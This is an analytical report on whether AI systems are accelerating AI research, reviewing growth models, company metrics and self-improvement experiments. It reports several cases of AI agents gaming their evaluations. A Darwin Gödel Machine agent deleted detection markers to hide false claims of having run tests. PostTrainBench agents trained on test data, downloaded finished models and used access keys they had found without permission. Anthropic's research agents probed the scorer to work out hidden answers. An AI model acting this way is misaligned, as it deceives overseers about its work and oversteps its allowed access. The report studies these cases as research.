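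This doesn't mean software is improving seven times as fast, because loss depends on both the software and the compute used for training, and OpenAI's curve doesn't separate them. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the earlier progress happened. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although the later model was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The line before 2026 therefore understates overall progress, and comparing the later line with it exaggerates the change.

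The growth model also suggests that a self-reinforcing loop did not cause the change by itself. When $r$ is 1.2, as in the first case above, software's percentage growth rate rises with $S^{0.1}$. To grow seven times as fast, software would first have to become $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, times as good. A sudden bend in the curve is more likely to come from a jump in research effort or compute, or from work that had accumulated earlier. The arrival of AI systems that are useful for research could be such a jump in effort, but we can't tell from the curve whether it was.

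In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues for the backlog explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated human research and then used compute it already had for larger runs. If so, the two slopes should be averaged. METR's fitted lines fall by about 0.19 over roughly four years, or 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-back code.

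Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer released a similar curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased models on the chart, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's backlog can't explain a drop at Anthropic, so gw's account is at best a partial explanation.

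Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had often assumed. This raises the estimate of software growth, since less compute produced the same capabilities. But it is little evidence of whether compute is a bottleneck, because that depends on the thousands of experiments before the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

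### Whether the loop has begun

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the feedback more directly. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that figure.

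In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive research labour must have become if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 1, the increase in labour productivity is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses the true figure is now about ten.

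If Cotra's numbers are right and experimental compute did not grow unusually fast, they are evidence against a very low $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so software could not have sped up two and a half times.

But experimental compute probably grew unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is compute. If both inputs quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase in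 compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain. The distinction between labour and compute matters a great deal for the model because better software can add to labour for free, while more chips cost money and take time to make.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company may have made the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic made it later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits part of this account. The acceleration it found coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and one of its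 four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

A one-time gain produces a steeper straight line, while a loop with an $r$ above 1 produces a curve that keeps getting steeper. The difference is small over a single year. If software improves sixfold in a year, the growth rate would end the year about 20% higher in the first of the two cases above and 16% lower in the second. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is much too wide to reveal a change that small. Several years of data, or unusually precise data from inside the companies, could reveal it.

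### Three scenarios and two forecasts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress follows an S-shaped curve and stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data, or because energy and chips run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results, and companies become many times more productive. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms.

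Anthropic thinks the second future is the most likely on present evidence and the first is unlikely, because no capability it measures has started to level off. This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the simplest S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the progress already made. A tenth of the way up, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, which would be very hard to notice in noisy data. The lack of levelling off therefore rules out a ceiling just above today's models, but not one several times higher.

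In the growth model, people remain a bottleneck in the second future, and the overall speed-up depends on how fast their share of the work shrinks. The third future removes that bottleneck but doesn't guarantee an explosion. If $r$ is below 1 or experiments need too many chips, each doubling would still take longer than the last, even in a laboratory with no human researchers. It is therefore reasonable to expect full automation without expecting continued acceleration.

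Forecasters who have seen the same data disagree widely. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, wrote in November that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are closer than the dates suggest, because full automation is harder than matching experts and a 20% chance within about two years is still substantial.

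AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind, and Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The progress in mathematics is good evidence that machines can have research ideas of the highest quality, but much weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, because no proof checker can confirm that a new training method works.

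## Experiments in which AI systems improved AI systems

The growth model depends on the assumption that AI systems can do research on AI. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in experiments ranging from speeding up one piece of code to several days of open-ended research. To judge how close an experiment comes to recursive self-improvement, it helps to know what improved, who chose the goal, who defined the score, and whether the resulting system or code was better at making further improvements.

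In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the earliest well-known design for a self-improving AI system and the one with the strictest standard for changes. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. This requirement protects it from bad changes but makes the design nearly unusable. Whether a change helps an AI system usually depends on data and surroundings that nobody can describe completely, so a proof is rarely possible.

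Automated architecture search used trial and error instead of proof. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. Each proposed network was trained to classify small pictures, and its accuracy became the proposer's reward. After 12,800 designs, the search had found one about as good as the best that people had devised. The winning network could only classify pictures, so it couldn't continue the process by designing a network itself.

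### AlphaEvolve and faster code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to search for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call it an evolutionary coding agent in *AlphaEvolve*. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that runs and scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve repeatedly shows a language model some of the best programs so far, asks for a modified version, and keeps the new program if it scores well. Google DeepMind (2025) used two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for more considered suggestions. The models' weights do not change, and improvements accumulate in the stored programs.

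Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better way of scheduling tasks in its data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Google Cloud. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, called TPUs, and had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation (Google DeepMind, 2026). VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported in 2025 that human chip designers had checked an earlier change AlphaEvolve made to a circuit.

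VentureBeat also points out that the faster kernel helps to train the Gemini models that run AlphaEvolve. This feedback loop is real but weak. Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and speeding up this kernel could not save that much. If making it 23% faster saved 1% of the total, it accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would save about 5%. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at proposing programs.

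People still do much of the difficult work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and writing a good one can be hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

Anthropic runs a smaller test of the same skill on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times as fast.

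A 52-fold speedup is almost as much as three fourfold speedups in a row, but it does not mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had presumably left much less room for improvement in Gemini's training code, where AlphaEvolve saved 1%. The human figure was also measured under a time limit, so we can infer little from it about how far a person would get in a month. Comparing models is more informative, because they all start from the same code. The comparison shows very rapid progress at a task where each idea can be timed and checked within minutes or hours.

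### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies a similar cycle to the agent doing the work. A coding agent consists of a language model and surrounding code that determines what instructions the model receives, how it views and edits files, and what happens after a failed attempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the surrounding code and keeps the model fixed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment).

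In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive and proposes an improvement based on that agent's failures on earlier tasks. The agent then edits a copy of its own code. The new version attempts programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, since a mediocre version may lead to a good one several generations later.

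After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. Its changes included more precise tools for editing files and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers ran the agent's code with other language models, so the improvement did not depend only on traits specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

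Rewriting a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at rewriting itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change, however good its descendants became, and the agents improved less. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that the modified agents were better at improving agents than the original was, but it comes from few runs because each takes about two weeks.

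The fixed model limits how much the agents can improve. Better tools help a model use what it already knows, but presumably no set of tools would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet as capable as a model released a year later. People also chose the tasks and wrote the procedure that selects agents from the archive. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and used markers in the logs to detect these claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

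### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a model by changing its weights. Each agent gets a small base model, which has only been through pretraining, and a test on which to improve its score. The agent has ten hours, one high-end graphics chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The rules forbid training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and another language model checks for violations.

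In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model with 4 billion weights at writing short Python functions. The base model got none of the test problems right. The agent found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test, and began training on 203,178 of the rest. This training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. When the trained model wouldn't load for testing, the agent added a missing file, and near the end it ran one more round of training with 30,000 examples. The final model got 37.3% right.

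The overall score is a weighted average across the tests. The weight of each test is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the versions that the models' own developers refined and $s_{\text{base}}$ that of the base models. Tests on which refinement usually helps little therefore count for more. Scores have risen quickly:

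| Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9 |
| Base models shown a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K3, on a later version of the test | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, on the same later version | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a separate evaluation | 36.4 |
| Developers' own refined models | 51.1 |

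The last three agents' scores come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Their evaluation of DeepSeek's model used different hardware and gave the agents extra guidance, but GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 there and 27.2 in the official results, so the figures seem roughly comparable.

Putting a few examples in the base models' prompts, without any training, raised their average to 18.1, not far below the best agent in March. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format. Function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formed command for a software tool, has a weight of only about 7%, but it supplied over a third of Opus 4.6's gain. On competition maths, Opus 4.6 raised accuracy from 1.7% to just 5%. These results suggest that much of the agents' early improvement came from teaching the models the required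 format.

Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had to make its version good at many things, while the agent could focus on that one test. Some agents also cheated by training on the test, downloading a finished model, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found.

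DeepSeek's model had another advantage in 10 of its runs because it trained the small model on answers from a larger one. The rules allow this technique, called distillation, but it can't produce the next leading model.

Gao and colleagues then tried to improve the trainers. They turned published research datasets into 281 model-training tasks and recorded leading models working on them. They discarded sessions that involved cheating or common mistakes, or that failed to improve the target model. They then trained two Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324 sessions. The larger one, with 35 billion weights, saw its PostTrainBench score rise from 13.1 to 30.0. The number of combinations in which it completed at least one valid training run rose from 15 to all 28.

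The result was slightly higher than GLM-5.2's 29.5, although Gao and colleagues describe the models that supplied the sessions as weaker than GLM-5.2. The filtering probably made this possible, because the student was trained only on its teachers' better work. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3 with filters for both bad conduct and failed outcomes, but 30.7 and 26.1 with only one of them.

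So training can improve a model's skill at training other models. The new trainer worked only on models much smaller than itself, though, and Gao and colleagues write that they "do not close the loop", meaning that they did not have it train its own successor. It also remained weak at training models for competition maths. The leading models had rarely improved a small model on difficult maths, so few successful sessions passed the filters for the trainer to learn from.

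### Nine research agents and a forum

In these benchmarks, agents mostly apply known methods. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which agents had to find new methods and could discuss them with each other. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety.

One experiment concerned how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Such systems were not yet available, so a weak model stood in for the people. It labelled training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learned from the labels. The aim was for the stronger model to learn the intended task without copying the weak model's errors.

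The weak model was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the strong one a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. On the main task, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. If $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{strong}}$ the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, and $a_{\text{max}}$ its accuracy after learning from correct ones, the score is the performance gap recovered:

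$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{max}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Each of the nine agents then received a workspace, basic training code and the researchers' versions of those methods. The agents shared a forum for findings and storage for code. A remote server scored their predictions without showing them the correct answers. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example receives, but no instructions on what to try next.

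The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

Many of their methods were fairly simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the labels that the weak model was most sure of, and then on all of them. Another, which scored 0.75, used the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, and favoured examples whose labels matched those of similar ones. A more elaborate method reached 0.93, partly by testing for consistency. A model that prefers reply A when it comes first should still prefer it when it comes second, and checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer.

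The comparison with the two researchers exaggerates the agents' lead. At eight hours a day, two people work 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Even so, $18,000 is a modest price for a research project, and the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 is large enough to be interesting despite the agents' extra hours.

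It is less clear how much of the 0.97 depended on the agents' conversation in the forum, because Wen and colleagues do not report a run with nine isolated agents. Agents could read about failed ideas and build on one another's code, and they did best when they could browse all the findings in their own workspace. When they began without separate directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and finished just under 0.7. Evidently, a few vague suggestions from people kept the group's ideas varied when sharing findings alone did not.

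The score helped the agents at least as much as the forum did. It let every agent tell promising ideas from useless ones, but agents also exploited it. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding task, where the strong model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

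Unlimited submissions can inflate a score even without such open cheating. As a made-up example, suppose chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 100 equally good methods will then appear about 0.075 better than it is. Some agents went further by training many versions with different random seeds, keeping the luckiest and building the next version from it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

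A fairer test is to use a method on tasks it was not developed for. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, both well above the human baselines. The next best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code. These results make it unlikely that the 0.97 was only an artefact of repeated submissions.

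Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. If they are right, nobody has tried the best method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge because they used only one simple way of prompting it to compare replies. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the ideas can't work on large models, but it does show that a high score on a small model doesn't guarantee any benefit to a large one.

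Anthropic seems to have understated the human contribution when it later wrote of the experiment that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." People chose a problem with an unusually clear measure of success, prepared the data, defined the score and caught the cheating. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in such research, and that was a large part of what people did here.

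### Which loops closed

| Experiment | What improved | Who chose the goal | Who wrote the score | Could the product improve AI better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | The design of image-recognition networks | Researchers | Researchers | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Code and circuits that Google uses | Google's staff | Usually the user | Slightly, through faster training of Gemini |
| Training-code test | The speed of a small training program | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
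| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code, but not its model | Researchers | Authors of existing coding tests | Yes, within the limits of the model |
| PostTrainBench | Small models' results on one test | Researchers | Authors of existing tests | Not tested |
| RSI-Dojo | A model's skill at training smaller ones | Researchers | Researchers | Yes, but nobody used it on itself |
| Anthropic's research agents | A way of training a strong model on weak labels | Researchers | Researchers | No gain for Claude so far |

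Only the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve fed their gains back into the system that produced them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent could do the next round of rewriting, so the feedback loop was complete, but it covered only the agent's code. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2026 system called Hyperagents extends this by making the improvement procedure editable too. AlphaEvolve's loop includes the language model, but it contributes only a 1% saving to a training process that people otherwise design and run.

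None of the other experiments closed the loop. RSI-Dojo came near, but a model that can refine a network with 4 billion weights in ten hours may not be able to improve one with 35 billion, where each experiment takes more computation and the easy gains from teaching format are gone. Anthropic tried applying a Claude agent's discovery to Claude Sonnet 4, but this produced no measurable gain. Anthropic had chosen the problem partly because a general solution could help train agents to judge research that has no clear score. If that worked, the agents' research would make later agents better researchers.

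No experiment in the table covers the whole job of building a successor, from choosing what to try, through pretraining, to deciding whether the result is better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Agents now beat skilled people at some parts of the job when a person supplies a reliable way to score results, but people still decided what counted as an improvement in all of these experiments.

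## How much of AI development is automated inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic give their agents messier work than these experiments did, and in 2026 both companies published figures on how well the agents do it. The figures cover some parts of AI development in detail and others hardly at all.

### The work of making a language model

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its tasks, such as "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", are too broad to be much use for AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. The table illustrates each phase with an invented project to make a language model better at reading long documents.

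| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Decide | Spend next month's chips on long documents rather than on maths |
| Design | Propose training on questions that draw on widely separated pages, and plan a fair comparison with the old method |
| Build | Write the training code and collect the documents |
| Run | Watch the training run and restart it when a chip fails |
| Analyse | Work out whether a higher score means better reading or only that test questions leaked into the training data |
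| Communicate | Write up the result for the team that decides what goes into the main model |

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. A 2 means a person does most of the work with AI's help, and a 4 means AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. A 5 means AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

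Epoch AI calls these ratings subjective, and it compiled the list from published work and brainstorming. The list describes how people do research today, so AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos, if they have other ways of sharing what they find. The share of automated tasks also would not show how close the process is to running by itself. If AI could do 57 of 60 tasks, or 95%, the process would still need people for the other three.

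### OpenAI's agents

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used these phases to classify its agents' output. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, which makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines.

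In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked less than the humans in total. An agent that runs around the clock counts as three workdays, so the figure would be about the same if every researcher kept one agent running constantly. It includes all the time agents run, even time spent on work that nobody ends up using.

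Some researchers also used the agents far more than others. The median researcher used more than \$600 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than \$7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending up to \$23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A decline in researchers' requests for human help is better evidence that agents are useful than some of OpenAI's more impressive-looking observations. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Messages also declined on one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests moved to. Experiments presumably still broke, so researchers were probably getting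 help from agents instead.

OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. In the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

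A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and counted only the tasks that agents completed without intervention. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the source of these figures, also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users.

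All these rates are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out probably makes the agents' success rates too high, because agents can usually check their own work as they go when a task has a clear outcome.

The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and its agents can do 40 of them. If the researchers hand over 50 tasks, including those 40, the agents succeed 80% of the time. A year later the agents can do 60, the researchers hand over all 100, and the success rate falls to 60% even though the agents have improved. The overall rate also depends on the mix of work. With success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, a team that hands over equal numbers of each gets 52% overall, while one that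 hands over three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task gets about 66%.

At OpenAI these effects may have worked in opposite directions. Researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks during 2026, which should have lowered the success rate, but also gave them more monitoring work, which should have raised it. The mix of tasks seems unlikely to explain the whole doubling, but nobody can tell how much of it reflects better agents unless there are results on a fixed set of tasks.

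### Claude's work at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that no person wrote by hand.

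In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article that reports this figure also gives the baseline as 2021–2025. That would make the increase larger, because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines of code ignores their quality. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

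Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the two companies used different tasks and judges, and OpenAI grouped its tasks by length rather than by how open-ended they were.

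In one of these open-ended tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but it was easy to tell when the crashes had stopped.

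Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to have published comparable figures. Google DeepMind has described individual results, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, and DeepSeek has explained how it trained its models. These accounts don't show how much of the work agents did, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic are typical.

### Whether more code means faster research

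Suppose an engineer spends half of each day writing code and the other half on related work, such as deciding what the code should do and checking the results. If every line needs a fixed amount of this related work, then even if writing code took no time, the engineer's output would only double. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible because the engineer would have only twice as much time for the related work.

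In a personal analysis that some colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of reasoning to examine what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies about the speed of research. The increase suggests either that AI sped up the other half of the work too, or that each line of code now gets less of that other work, in which case the extra code might add little. One reader replied to Kwa that teams may be trying many more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

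Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they would not have been made without Claude, so they did not save four years of anyone's time.

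Researchers can avoid these problems by timing people on the same kind of task with and without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe problems with it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which changed who took part.

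Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. If a developer spends an hour supervising three agents on three separate tasks, each task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an average speedup of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. These figures are probably too low, given who had dropped out.

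The simplest alternative is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by the same month. The two results may be compatible, since a person who completes four times as many tasks with AI would usually have done the most valuable ones without it.

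There are good reasons to doubt both. METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's own experiment was measuring a slowdown at that time, although it measured time rather than value and involved different people. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between people's perceived and actual speed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for providing little evidence, citing its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

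METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone has AI, this design should put off fewer people, but it can't measure the benefit of AI as a whole. It also counts people's hours rather than the agents'. The task came with a clear score, and people who have to choose their own problem may gain less from the newer model.

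None of these studies measures whether the companies' models are improving faster, which is the purpose of the code and experiments. Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

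The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document American companies file before going public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

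Cotra also mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models now make them about 12 times faster. This is close to the tenfold rise in labour productivity that Cotra calculated from the doubled pace of progress. The match adds little support to either figure, because Cotra's depends on uncertain assumptions and the staff's is another self-report.

### Choosing problems and judging results

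The AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Their predictions have held up well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence of automation is strongest for building and running things, and weakest for deciding what to do. The remaining disagreement is about how much those decisions matter.

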